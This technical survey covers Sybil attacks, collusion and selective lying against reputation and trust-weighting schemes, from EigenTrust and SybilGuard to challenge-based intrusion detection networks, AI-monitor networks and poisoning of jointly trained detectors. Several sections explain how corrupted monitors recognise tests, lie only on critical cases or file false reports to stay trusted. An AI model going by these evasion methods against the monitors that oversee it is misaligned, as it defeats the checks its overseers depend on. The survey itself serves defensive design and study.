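The sum gives more weight to ratings from reputable members. The last term reserves a share a of the total weight for the members listed in p, which the designers trust in advance. Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing the network's founders for this list. In a simulated network of a thousand members, the weights settled in fewer than ten rounds.

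The reserved share matters because of colluding rings. Suppose a network has three honest monitors and two colluders, X and Y. Each honest monitor gives 45% of its trust to each of the other two and 10% to X, which has behaved well towards them. X and Y give all their trust to each other. With no reserved share, a tenth of the honest monitors' weight moves to the ring every round and none comes back. If all five start with equal weight, the ring holds 79% of the total after ten rounds, and its share approaches 100% over time.

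With 20% of the weight reserved for A, the ring's share settles at 29% (16% for X and 13% for Y), while A has 34% and B and C have 19% each. Reserving 50% cuts the ring's share to 9%, but half the weight then depends on the designers' judgement of A. If A is corrupted, the reserved share goes to the attacker.

For any reserved share a, the ring's weight equals (1 − a)/a times the trust that honest members send it each round. Adding more fakes to the ring wouldn't change this weight. A network that counts weight instead of members therefore has some protection against fake identities, as long as honest members don't rate them well.

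Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with about a hundred members. When 40% of them colluded and sent only fake files, around 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and around 10% with it. Colluders did better by sending genuine files part of the time. When they did so half the time, 28% of all downloads were fake. Dividing the work was even more efficient. Some colluders behaved perfectly and used the reputation they earned to recommend the others. With about 500 genuine uploads, such a group achieved around 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as colluders who each sent both genuine and fake files.

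EigenTrust also gave unknown members a 10% chance of being chosen, so that honest newcomers could earn a reputation. An attacker with thousands of identities can fill the pool of unknown members, using each identity once and then discarding it, which also crowds out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm doesn't address a member that sends one virus in every hundred files. This gap was tolerable for file sharing in 2003, but among monitors it leaves room for colluders to vote honestly in most cases and dishonestly in the one that matters.

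### Copying the graph

The ring's total weight doesn't depend on how many fakes it contains, but X's own weight does. If X worked alone and rated nobody, EigenTrust would pass X's trust to A, and X would get 7% of the weight. Creating one fake partner, Y, raises X's share to 16%.

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones that give everyone the same score. A reputation function is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the members changes nothing. It is Sybilproof if no member can use fake identities to catch up with a higher-ranked member.

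To prove this, suppose monitor 1 has the best score of ten monitors, and monitor 7, which has a worse score, is hostile. Monitor 7 registers ten fakes and has them rate one another exactly as the ten real monitors do. Swapping every monitor with its copy leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric function must give monitor 1 and its copy the same score. The attacker now owns an identity that ties for first place, even though no honest monitor has rated any of its fakes. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, includes the stronger theorem that no symmetric function is Sybilproof even if each attacker can add only one extra identity.

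The copying trick fails when the function measures trust from a fixed starting member. If the founder's monitor is the starting point and nobody connected to it has rated the copies, the copies score zero. One such function treats each rating as a pipe with limited capacity and scores each member by the maximum flow from the starting member to that member. Flow reaches an attacker's fake identities only through the attacker, so they can't raise the attacker's score.

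Under maximum flow, an attacker can still raise its rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose monitor V has a score of 0.6, and monitor W has 0.8, of which 0.3 flows through V. V can cut W's score to 0.5 and move ahead by withdrawing its rating of W. Loiseau lists another function, PathRank, as preventing attackers from improving either their score or their rank. PathRank uses only the shortest path from the start to each member, with stronger ratings counting as shorter links. Any member ranked above V is closer to the start, so its shortest path can't pass through V, and V can't lengthen it. But PathRank ignores every rating off the shortest path, so one mistaken rating near the start can decide the scores of many members.

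A fixed starting point isn't enough by itself, since EigenTrust starts from A and one fake identity still doubled X's score. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposed stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another.

### Fakes with few friends

Instead of ratings, a network can use relationships that exist outside it. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) is based on the observation that an attacker can create any number of fakes and link them to one another, but has to persuade a real person to link to one of them. Links between honest members and fakes, known as attack edges, should therefore be scarce, however many fakes the attacker creates.

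SybilGuard looks for this bottleneck by having members trace long random routes along the links. An honest member accepts a stranger if their routes cross. Honest members are well connected, so their routes usually cross, but a fake's route must pass through an attack edge to reach the honest region. In a network of n honest members, SybilGuard accepts at most on the order of √n log n fakes per attack edge. SybilLimit, a successor that uses many shorter routes, reduces this to the order of log n, or about 10 to 30 fakes per attack edge in a network of a million users. A later vote-counting design limits the flow from the vote collector, much as the maximum-flow score does, and allows about one bogus vote per attack edge.

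These bounds are strong for a network of a million users but help little in a network of ten companies, where ten fake identities admitted through one carelessly accepted link would be enough to tie a vote. The bounds also fail if the attacker obtains more than roughly √n / log n links for SybilGuard or n / log n for SybilLimit.

Real social networks fit the assumptions poorly. The proofs need the honest members to form one well-mixed region, but people cluster by school, employer and country, with few links between clusters. Researchers who compared the defences found that all of them essentially rank members by how well they are connected to a trusted one, so an honest member in a distant cluster can look like a fake. Attack edges were also more common than expected, because many people accept friend requests from strangers out of curiosity. Companies would presumably be more careful about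 signing agreements. But a network of monitoring companies might also split by country or industry, and honest members of a small regional group could then look like fakes too.

### A budget for damage

Yu et al. also gave a reason to doubt any reputation system based on past behaviour. A fake identity can behave well for a while and then do more harm than it did good. For example, a member of a backup network can store one file and later delete someone else's. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method, the influence limiter, that makes this trade between good behaviour and later harm explicit. Resnick and Sami developed it for sites that recommend books or films, where sellers pay for false ratings.

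The limiter processes ratings in order, and the system records how far each one moves the prediction. Once the true outcome is known, the system credits the member who submitted the rating if the move reduced the error and debits the member if it increased the error. The damage a member can do on the next case can't exceed its accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n. An attacker with n identities can therefore do at most c of net damage across all cases.

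In a simplified version, a monitor's credit is the fraction by which it can pull the network's score towards its own, and a newcomer starts with a credit of 0.01. Suppose the network puts the chance that an agent is harmful at 0.5, the newcomer puts it at 0.9, and the agent turns out to be harmful. The newcomer's squared error is 0.24 lower than the network's (0.01 against 0.25), so its credit grows by 24%. After 22 such cases, its credit passes 1 and it has full influence. If the starting credit were a hundred times smaller, to allow for a hundred times as many fakes, this would take 43 cases. The waiting time and the information that the network discards from each honest member both grow only with the logarithm of the number of fakes.

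Resnick and Sami proved that no method can do fundamentally better, because an informed member and a lucky guesser look alike at first. If a thousand fakes guess at random between "harmful" and "harmless", about one will be right on all of the first ten cases. A robust system has to ignore that one for a while, and honest newcomers for just as long. No useful system can protect against an unlimited number of fakes, because it would have to ignore everyone. The influence limiter therefore needs some outside limit on the number of identities.

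The guarantee also has gaps that matter for monitors. It covers total prediction error and counts every case equally, so a monitor can gain credit on 22 trivial cases and use it to mislead on one that protects a large payment. An operator could measure credit in money instead, but few honest monitors would then have enough to influence the most important cases. The method also depends on learning the truth about each case, and a missed attack may never be discovered. The limiter also penalizes a monitor only for the immediate effect of its rating, not for misleading later raters.

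Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compared work on reputation systems to cryptography before it had proofs. He wrote that many reputation systems rely on keeping their algorithms secret or avoiding high stakes. A network of monitors can't avoid high stakes, and a member that turns hostile will probably know the algorithm. Christiano proposed a system with a guarantee proved under very pessimistic assumptions.

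### What a second identity should cost

Reputation needs a limit on identities, so a network's designers have to choose how to impose one. The main options place different burdens on attackers and honest applicants.

| Requirement | What an attacker pays for each identity | Whom it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Registering a company, or forging or buying whatever else the certifier checks | Volunteers, informal groups, firms in countries the certifier can't check |
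| Invitation | Deceiving, bribing or breaking into a member | New firms without contacts |
| Deposit | Tied-up money, which it loses if caught | Small organisations |
| Probation | Time, and some honest work | Every newcomer, temporarily |

The cost of winning a vote depends on the number of honest members as well as the cost of each identity. If each identity requires a $10,000 deposit, an attacker needs eleven identities and $110,000 to outvote ten honest monitors, but about $10 million to outvote a thousand. Deposits therefore protect large networks better than small ones. They deter an attack only if the network can prove misconduct, which is difficult when a corrupted monitor can claim that someone fooled it. If the network confiscates deposits for honest mistakes, well-behaved members will leave.

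Probation delays an attacker no longer for a hundred fakes than for one, because they can all wait through the same three months. It works better against members that misbehave and return under a new name, which Loiseau calls whitewashing and proposes to stop with an entry fee. If members join by invitation, one corrupted member can invite any number of fakes unless the network limits invitations. But invitations leave a record of who admitted whom, so when one fake is discovered, the network can examine everyone its sponsor invited.

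Kamvar and colleagues suggested another obstacle to creating fake identities, a puzzle that people can solve and computers can't, such as reading distorted text. AI models can now read such text, and the members of a monitoring network are AI models anyway. For a network of ten companies, certificates plus a limit on invitations are probably the best choice. The companies can afford the checks, and the few outsiders they exclude could still submit evidence without a vote.

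### One operator, a thousand copies

Douceur's proof assumes that it is clear where one entity ends and the next begins. This is less clear for AI monitors, because one company can run a thousand copies of a model, each with its own name, signing key and log. None of these identities is fake in the usual sense, but if each copy has a vote, the company has the power of a Sybil attacker even if it means no harm.

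The right unit to count depends on the danger. For corruption it is the operator, because one dishonest manager or one break-in can change all thousand copies at once. For honest error it is closer to the underlying model. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.9, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones under the formula for effective votes. Two companies that rent the same model therefore count as two when the danger is bribery, but as little more than one when it is a log entry written to fool that model.

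One vote per operator is therefore a reasonable starting rule, with a cap on the combined weight of operators that use the same model. To apply the cap, a network needs suppliers to disclose which model each product uses, or it could try to detect shared models from behaviour. FoolsGold, a defence for jointly trained detectors, gives less weight to members whose updates are too similar, but honest members with the same model and similar data can also produce similar updates.

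Separate names for the copies are still useful outside the vote. Copies that guard different systems see different things, and an alert should show which copy saw the activity and where. Each copy can sign its alerts with its own key, and a certificate can tie that key to the operator. Analysts can then trace an alert to the copy that sent it without giving that copy a vote.

Reputation should also belong to the operator. An operator can delete a copy with a bad record and start an identical one in seconds, so attaching the record to the copy would make whitewashing very easy. Conversely, if an operator replaces the model but keeps the name, the new model inherits a reputation it didn't earn, and the network should probably put it on probation even though the company is an old member. Copies also make probation easier to pass. With enough computing time, a fake monitor that runs a capable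 model can judge ordinary cases correctly for months and build the same record as an honest member.

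## Simulations and testbeds of trust weighting in intrusion detection networks

In a collaborative intrusion detection network, a detector that can't classify something suspicious queries other members and weights their answers by past accuracy, much as the ten monitors might. Researchers have built such networks in simulation, and a few on working office networks, and made some members give false answers.

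To weight a member by its past accuracy, the others need cases where they know the right answer. An administrator may need days to establish whether a real alert was right, so many of these networks also use test messages. A test message looks like an ordinary request for advice, but the sender already knows the answer. It may describe an old attack that an administrator has verified, a known piece of malware, or traffic caught by a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. Later papers call these messages "challenges".

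Testing lets a detector learn which peers to trust with less risk than a buyer on a shopping site, who has to risk money to find out about a seller. The detector can test an unfamiliar peer twenty times a day without acting on any of the answers.

### How one detector scores another

Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, set out a detailed design of this kind, and later researchers have mostly attacked or repaired designs like it. Each detector keeps its own scores for the members it consults and ignores members' opinions of one another. Answers run from 0 for harmless to 1 for highly dangerous. After each test, the detector gives the answer a satisfaction score, which depends on the right answer r, the received answer a and the test's difficulty d:

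score = 1 − ((a − r) / m)^(d/c₂) if a is higher than r

score = 1 − (c₁(r − a) / m)^(d/c₂) otherwise

Here m is the larger of c₁r and 1 − r. The simulation used c₁ = 1.5 and c₂ = 1. Suppose the right answer and the difficulty are both 0.5. An answer of 0.8 scores 0.37, while an answer of 0.2, equally far off, scores 0.23, because c₁ penalizes underestimating a danger more than exaggerating it. If the test were easy, with a difficulty of 0.1, the answer of 0.8 would score only 0.09.

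The detector rounds each score to one of several levels (ten in the simulation) and counts how many of a member's answers fall into each. It then fits these counts with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for estimating the probabilities of several outcomes. The counts start at a small equal amount per level, and their total, the prior weight, determines how much evidence it takes to change the detector's initial estimate of a newcomer. Before adding a new answer, the detector multiplies every existing count by λ^Δt, where Δt is the time since the last answer and λ is the forgetting factor. If λ is 0.9 and time is measured in days, a week-old answer counts about half as much as a new one.

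To calculate a member's trust value T, the detector multiplies each level's weight by that level's share of the counts and adds the results. It calculates the standard deviation σ of this estimate, which shrinks as evidence accumulates, and uses T − 2σ as a cautious lower bound. It accepts a member's answer only if the lower bound reaches a threshold, 0.8 in the simulation. The final verdict is the average of the accepted answers, weighted by each member's T.

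This weighting makes little difference among members that pass the threshold. A member with perfect trust counts at most 1.25 times as much as one at 0.8, so the result is close to a simple average. Most of the protection comes from the threshold, which determines who may vote.

New members go on a probation list, where they answer test messages without influencing any verdict. The detector drops a member early if even the optimistic estimate, T + 2σ, falls below a minimum. Members that last the full period join the regular list, which has a fixed capacity. When it is full, the least trusted members leave. Members clearly above or below the threshold get two tests a day, those probably just below it get ten, and those probably just above it get twenty.

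### A worked example with two levels

To simplify the calculation, suppose answers are either good, worth 1, or bad, worth 0. The prior weight is 10, split evenly between good and bad, the forgetting factor is 0.9 a day, and ten test results arrive at the end of each day.

A newcomer gives only good answers. On the first day, the initial counts shrink to 4.5 each and ten good answers arrive, so trust is 14.5/19, or 0.76. On the second day, the counts become 23.05 good and 4.05 bad, and trust passes 0.8, reaching 0.85.

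A member that has answered well for months has about 100 good answers on its record. The record stops growing there because each day it gains ten answers and loses a tenth of those it holds. If the member turns hostile and answers every test wrongly, it has 90 good and 10 bad answers after one day, and 81 good and 19 bad after two. Its trust is still 0.81 after the second day and falls to 0.73 on the third.

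In the table, the figure in brackets is the lower bound.

| End of day | Honest newcomer, 10 tests a day | Trusted member turned hostile, 10 tests a day | Trusted member turned hostile, tests rise to 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 (0.57) | 0.90 (0.84) | 0.82 (0.74) |
| 2 | 0.85 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.68 (0.60) |
| 3 | 0.89 (0.79) | 0.73 (0.64) | 0.57 (0.49) |
| 4 | 0.92 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.56) | 0.49 (0.40) |

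With twenty tests a day, the hostile member's trust falls below 0.8 on the second day instead of the third. It falls faster only because the rate rises after the member turns hostile. If the network had always sent twenty tests a day, the member would have had 200 good answers when it turned hostile, and its trust would have fallen as slowly as with ten a day.

Judging members by the lower bound removes the hostile member a day earlier in both cases, but it also keeps the honest newcomer from voting until day four. A larger prior weight would make newcomers wait longer but would hardly affect the long-trusted member, whose initial counts have faded.

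Trust takes longer to regain than to lose. If the hostile member lied for months and then reformed, it would need sixteen days of perfect answers for its trust to return above 0.8. The forgetting factor applies equally to good and bad answers, so the difference comes entirely from setting the threshold near the top of the scale.

### What the simulation found

Fung and colleagues scattered simulated detectors over a four-by-four grid and gave each a low, medium or high level of expertise. Detectors with high expertise usually judged cases correctly, while those with low expertise were often wrong. When all the detectors were honest, one with 30 advisers needed about 30 days of testing before its trust values settled and matched the advisers' real expertise.

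They then gave one detector 40 dishonest advisers, all experts, in four groups. One group reported the opposite of the true danger, another always exaggerated it, and a third always played it down. The last, the "maximal harm" group, chose whichever false answer would distort the verdict most, such as "no risk" for a medium risk. This group ended with the lowest trust, followed by the group that reported opposites. Exaggerators kept more trust than advisers that played dangers down, because the satisfaction score penalises false alarms less. That is defensible for a company that fears missed attacks, but it helps an attacker who wants to get a competitor's agent blocked.

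Fung and colleagues also simulated an earlier model from *A Trust-Aware, P2P-Based Overlay for Intrusion Detection*, by Duma, Karresand and colleagues. It counts successes s, where a member warned of a real attack, and failures u, where it missed an attack or raised a false alarm. Trust is (s − u)/(s + u), scaled down while s + u is below a set minimum. If the minimum is ten, eight correct warnings with no failures give a trust of 0.8. In the simulation, newcomers reached 0.8 within the first day under this model, compared with four to five days under the Dirichlet model with a prior weight of 10. The Dirichlet model took longer than the two days in the worked example, probably because simulated newcomers didn't answer every test perfectly.

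The older model also never discounts old observations. After 100 successes, a member that turns hostile needs 12 failures to fall below 0.8, and after 1,000 successes it needs 112. An attacker can therefore lie for longer if it first behaves well for longer. The forgetting factor removes this advantage by limiting how much past good behaviour can count in a member's favour.

In the betrayal test, one detector consulted seven others. Six were honest and varied in expertise, and the seventh was an expert that answered honestly for 50 days and then switched to maximal harm. The quality of the combined verdicts fell sharply on the first day of the attack under all three models that Fung and colleagues compared, including their own earlier one. It then recovered, much faster in the two models with a forgetting factor. The initial drop matters most for monitors because one day may be all an attacker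 needs. No score built from past answers can prevent this drop, because the member's record is excellent until it first gives a false answer.

Another test used fifteen advisers, some of whom lied together for two days and then behaved well for six. The Dirichlet model kept detecting intrusions as the share of malicious members rose to 80%, which Fung and colleagues described as success against a dishonest majority. But they drew the liars from the experts, who made up only a third of the advisers. If the 80% refers to experts, at most four of the fifteen advisers lied.

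The design caught the simulated attackers partly because they lied often enough. In the two-level example with ten tests a day, trust in a member on this two-day, six-day cycle ends each honest spell at 0.82, but its lower bound never reaches 0.8, so the member's answers never count. A member that lied one day in twenty would never fall below 0.8 by either measure.

A final set of simulations tested how members choose partners. With 100 honest detectors and 50 dishonest ones, the honest detectors ended with few dishonest partners, and the dishonest ones mostly consulted one another. Liars therefore lose access to good advice, which gives members a reason to be honest but wouldn't deter an attacker that joined only to mislead the others.

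### The claim that collusion does no harm

Fung and colleagues wrote that "peers will not be adversely affected by collusion attacks", partly because each detector relies on its own experience, so colluders gain nothing by praising one another or smearing honest members. This reasoning is sound, and the design avoids the problem of colluding rings found in reputation systems where members rate one another.

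The argument also relies on members being unable to recognise test messages, so that anyone who lies on real requests must also lie on tests and will soon lose the right to vote. That holds for colluders who lie often, but colluders can do a lot of damage on a single case. Suppose ten equally trusted members judge a case, and four of them are colluders whose records have been perfect until now. If the six honest members answer 0.9 and the colluders answer 0, the combined answer falls from 0.9 to 0.54.

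Colluders who are helping with a new attack know what it looks like, and they can be fairly sure that a request describing it is real, because tests describe attacks that somebody has already identified. They therefore don't need to recognise tests in general. More tests wouldn't solve this, since nobody can write a test about an attack that nobody has discovered.

AI monitors may weaken the assumption further. A language model may have been trained on public descriptions of old attacks, so a test drawn from them might measure its memory more than its judgement. Companies could build tests from private cases instead, but each company has a limited supply, and every test reveals a case to a possible opponent.

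### Members that lie selectively

In *Design and Evaluation of Advanced Collusion Attacks on Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2016) questioned a different assumption, that malicious members always lie. They simulated 20 detectors, let trust settle, and made three expert detectors malicious on day 45. When the three lied on every message, their trust quickly fell below 0.8. When each lied at random on half the messages, two stayed above 0.8 until the test ended around day 70. The third fell below 0.8 from about day 55 to day 60 and then recovered.

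Meng and colleagues repeated the random version on a real network of 25 machines at an information centre, and none of the three malicious members fell below the threshold. They concluded that test-based trust can't reliably catch such members. They suggested sending more tests, despite the extra traffic, or adding other evidence, such as signs of malicious network packets.

These results are hard to reconcile with the description of the attack. A member that can't recognise tests and lies in half of all its messages should also lie on about half the tests. In the two-level example, its trust would fall below 0.8 on the fifth day and approach 0.5. Even if some lies earned partial credit, an average above 0.8 would be surprising. The paper points out that tests were only a small part of the traffic, which limits how many lies the tests catch but doesn't change the proportion of tests answered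 falsely. Perhaps the malicious members lied on fewer tests than intended. The general point that occasional lying can go unpunished is sound, but these curves are weak evidence for how much lying would go unpunished in a network.

Li, Meng and Kwok (2018), in *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks on Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, studied a member that consistently tells the truth to some members and lies to others. This is a Byzantine fault, the kind that prevents three generals from reaching agreement in the Byzantine generals problem. In a simulation of 15 detectors, one detector judged a hostile expert partly or wholly from the reports of six partners.

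| How A knew D | Partners D lied to | Simulation | Real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through partners | 2 of 6 | Fell below 0.8 after about 15 days, then recovered for a time | Hovered around 0.8 |
| Only through partners | 3 of 6 | Fell below 0.8 after 15 days and stayed there | Fell faster than in the simulation |
| Directly as well, with D honest to A | 2 of 6 | Stayed mostly between 0.81 and 0.82 | Never fell below 0.8 |
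| Directly as well, with D honest to A | 3 of 6 | Hovered around 0.8 | Fell for ten days, then hovered around 0.8 |

The real network had 26 machines and belonged to an IT company. The results agree across the two settings, which makes them more credible than results from simulation alone, although each curve shows only one malicious member.

The attack is less damaging in the original design, where A doesn't use its partners' opinions. A would trust D, but D would be giving A honest answers. The partners that received lies would notice from their own tests and drop D. A would lose only the early warning that D was lying elsewhere. Accepting second-hand reports supplies that warning, but it also lets a selective liar turn A's partners against one another. A network could reduce the conflict by having members exchange the signed answers they received, so that A could see for itself that D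 had contradicted known facts.

A third kind of attack targets the secrecy of the tests. A 2019 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks against Insider Attacks via Trust Management*, describes malicious members that compare the messages they receive to work out which are real requests, and then lie only on those. In experiments, such members kept their trust above the threshold. Testing does the most harm in this situation because it makes the liars appear reliable.

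### Proposed repairs

One of the three fixes the thesis proposes gives more influence to members that have proven they can detect the kind of attack in question. This helped identify both members that recognised real requests and members that lied selectively, but assigning the ability scores automatically remained difficult. The fix also concentrates influence in a few experts, which gives attackers more reason to corrupt them.

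*Identifying Passive Message Fingerprint Attacks via Honey Challenge in Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, presents another fix, in which the network sends tests in much the same way as real requests so that comparing messages reveals less. According to the thesis, this made the network more robust in both simulated and practical settings.

The remaining repair puts a test inside every real request. The sender adds an alert whose severity it already knows, so a member that lies about everything in the request exposes itself. *Towards Securing Challenge-Based Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks via Message Verification* (2018) reports that this identified malicious members and lowered their trust quickly, again in both kinds of network. This repair seems the most useful of the three because it removes the difference between a test and a request instead of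 trying to hide it. But a malicious member could still pass the test by lying only about the item that concerns its own attack and answering the rest honestly, including the added alert.

Another way to use members' records is to estimate each member's error rates and combine their verdicts by probability. In Fung and Boutaba's *Design and Management of Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, a detector calculates the probability of an attack from its advisers' verdicts and their past rates of correct and false alarms. It raises an alarm when that probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. If a missed attack costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the detector raises an alarm when the probability of an attack exceeds 10%. In their simulation, this rule produced more false alarms than simple or weighted averaging,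 but fewer missed attacks and the lowest total cost.

The calculation assumes that monitors err independently. Suppose one case in a hundred is harmful and three monitors, each with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, all report harm. If they are independent, the chance of harm is 78%. If all three repeat the verdict of one shared model, it is under 7%. The same three reports should therefore raise an alarm in the first case but not in the second, and the monitors' individual records don't show which case applies.

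### What the experiments can establish

In most of these studies, the researchers who designed the defence or the attack also decided how the attackers behaved. The attackers in Fung and colleagues' simulations lied heavily and failed, while those in Meng and colleagues' lied less and mostly succeeded. Neither result measures how likely a real attacker is to succeed, because a real attacker would study the network and choose a strategy accordingly. In *Resistance of Trust Management Systems Against Malicious Collectives*, Novotný and Zavoral observed that researchers usually test trust systems only against simple strategies. They simulated five systems against a range of malicious strategies, and most of the traditional systems proved vulnerable.

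In simulations, the detectors' errors also follow a formula, their expertise is a fixed number, and the experimenter knows the truth about every case. Real detectors receive software updates, face new kinds of attack, and share blind spots. The tests on real networks remove some of these simplifications, but each involved about 25 machines, and the researchers planted the malicious members themselves.

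The studies of selective lying also report trust values, not how many attacks the network missed. Trust values don't measure harm, since a malicious member with trust of 0.81 may do little harm if twenty honest members outvote it, while one with trust of 0.79 may already have done damage.

Vasilomanolakis, Habib and colleagues compared four trust schemes in *Towards Trust-aware Collaborative Intrusion Detection* and called for a common method of evaluating them. The experiments they describe had almost nothing in common. Duma and colleagues released a worm on a virtual network of 36 machines and found that more machines survived when they shared alerts. Requiring a larger number of trusted members to confirm an alert reduced the influence of liars and the number of false alarms, but let the worm infect more machines.

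Another scheme in the survey, from Perez and colleagues, spreads trusted and less trusted sensors evenly across a network so that no part relies only on the less trusted ones. In a simulation of 500 sensors, this raised the sensors' agreement about real attacks from 0.31 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is full confidence that the attack is real. But sensors gain reputation by agreeing with the event's trust score, which comes from the sensors' weighted votes. A group that wins one false vote would therefore gain reputation, while the honest sensors that disagreed would lose it. Test messages avoid this problem because their answers don't depend on the vote.

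The fourth scheme, also from Perez and colleagues, collects recommendations about newcomers from other parts of the network. It kept its accuracy when up to about 20% of members were malicious. This figure can't be compared directly with Fung and colleagues' 80%, because the attackers, tasks and measures of success all differed.

### Recent work on live software and AI agents

At least one downloadable intrusion detector, Slips, includes trust weighting. Slips is a free program from the Czech Technical University in Prague that uses machine learning to find malicious network traffic. *Production Implementation of P2P Trust Systems for Intrusion Detection Software* (Otta, 2025) added a module called Fides, which weights reports from other copies of Slips across the internet. Otta's tests checked that the components worked and communicated with one another, but did not test the trust scores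 against hostile members.

The evidence for the scores comes from earlier simulations by Lukáš Forst. According to the Slips documentation, *Fides module. Global P2P Threat Ingelligence Sharing*, Fides can stay accurate when malicious members control 75% of the network, provided that the remaining 25% are trusted. The result depends largely on that condition. In a simple weighted vote, a quarter of the members at full weight will outvote the other three quarters if the average weight of those others is below one third. Fides gets this advance trust from organisations, which are groups whose members hold signed proof that they belong. Its resistance to malicious members therefore depends on how carefully those organisations admit members. Slips leaves the module off by default.

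The thesis *Modely důvěry pro distibuované sdílení dat v nedůvěryhodné síti* describes an earlier trust model for Slips that scores other members by how they behave on the network instead of by what they report. Members can't change each other's scores by spreading opinions, and the model would catch a compromised machine that starts attacking its neighbours. But a machine that sends only harmless traffic and false reports would still score well.

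*IPEK* (2026) simulated vehicle networks, in which cars warn one another about events on the road. Between 10% and 40% of the members were attackers that built trust by being honest about trivial events, then lied about critical ones. Taking each event's importance into account improved detection of these attackers, with slightly worse results when attackers followed other patterns. It was also essential to weight members' ratings of one another by the rater's credibility. The system remained weak against members that alternate between good and bad behaviour, and its results held only when attackers made up no more than about one third of the network. To improve on this, the paper proposes using evidence that doesn't come from the members, such as data from roadside sensors. AI monitors could use server logs in a similar way, if the company under suspicion doesn't control those logs.

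No published study seems to have measured trust weighting on live alerts with real hostile members, or in a network of AI monitors. The nearest recent work, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), simulated language-model agents that competed for customers or fished from shared stocks and could report one another for breaking rules. Half the agents in each group were bad, and any report removed its target. In two of the three settings, bad agents filed so many false reports that good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some of these bad agents had not been told to abuse the reports. They ran on models made less trustworthy by further training, unrelated to the task, on insecure code or bad advice.

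Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its reports over time, with growing penalties for repeated false reports. Their best version removed half as many good agents as the simple rule while removing the same share of bad ones. Without growing penalties, an agent could offset each false report with a true one.

*MiniRep* (2026) considers agents that answer honestly until they have a high reputation. Three such agents out of ten can outvote the other seven with a wrong answer if their average weight is more than 2.3 times that of the honest agents. Fung and colleagues' rule prevents this by limiting the ratio to 1.25, but such a narrow range of weights also limits how far one excellent monitor can correct several mediocre ones. *MiniRep* keeps the reputation weights and also checks the quality of each current answer before counting it.

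*DART* (2026) tested its method on 19 honest agents and three malicious ones that turned hostile in round 30. The method isolated all three malicious agents and none of the honest ones. The result is encouraging, but the designers programmed the attackers, and three attackers are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

Testing every answer would take a lot of resources, so *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tried updating trust on only a random 20% of questions after a warm-up period. The agents can't see or change the scores others give them. Each agent receives its neighbours' scores as text, with instructions to calculate a weighted tally and follow the most trusted side. The weighting therefore works only if the language model follows the instructions, whereas an intrusion detector applies its weights by arithmetic. A network of AI monitors could avoid that risk by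 having ordinary software calculate the tally.

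## Experiments on poisoning detectors that are trained together

Members of a network can also learn from each other's data by training one detector together, without exchanging cases or verdicts. The usual method is federated learning, which *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes as a repeated cycle. A server sends out the current model, the members train it further on their own data and return their updates, and the server combines the updates into the next version. Google has used federated learning for word prediction on its phone keyboard, and more than ten drug companies have used it to search for new drugs.

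In federated averaging, the standard way to combine updates, members with more data count for more:

g = Σᵢ (|Dᵢ| / N) gᵢ

gᵢ is member i's update, |Dᵢ| is the number of examples it trained on, and N is the total for all members. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) points out that a member can gain weight just by copying its examples, because the server can't see anyone's data. A corrupted member doesn't need the extra weight, though.

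### One bad number among three

Suppose three monitors with equal weight are training a detector. For one parameter, the two honest monitors send changes of 0.2 and 0.4. The third monitor is corrupted, and its target for the average is −5. It sends 3 × (−5) − 0.2 − 0.4 = −15.6, which makes the average exactly −5.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one member can set a weighted sum to any value, in all parameters at once, if every member has a fixed, nonzero weight. It has to know the other updates to hit its target exactly, but a close guess gets it near the target. If the corrupted monitor's guess for the sum of the honest numbers is off by 0.3, the average misses the target of −5 by only 0.1.

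The simplest remedy is the coordinate-wise median, where the server takes the middle of the values it has received for each parameter. Here the values are −15.6, 0.2 and 0.4, so the result is 0.2. A trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.2 when k = 1. Both rules need an honest majority, and k has to be at least the number of corrupted members.

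The corrupted monitor can still choose any result between 0.2 and 0.4. Small shifts like this add up, because a detector may have a billion parameters. If an attacker shifts each by 0.1, the whole update moves by 0.1 times the square root of a billion, or about 3,200. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) classes the median and trimmed mean as weak because their worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

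### Choosing the update with the closest neighbours

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. To withstand f corrupted members out of n, the server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then adopts only the update with the lowest score. The proof requires n > 2f + 2, so withstanding one corrupted member takes a group of at least five. A group of ten can withstand three, and a group of twelve can withstand four.

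Suppose five monitors send updates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and −15.6, and f = 1. Each update's score is then the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The server adopts 0.3 because it has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The corrupted update, −15.6, scores about 500.

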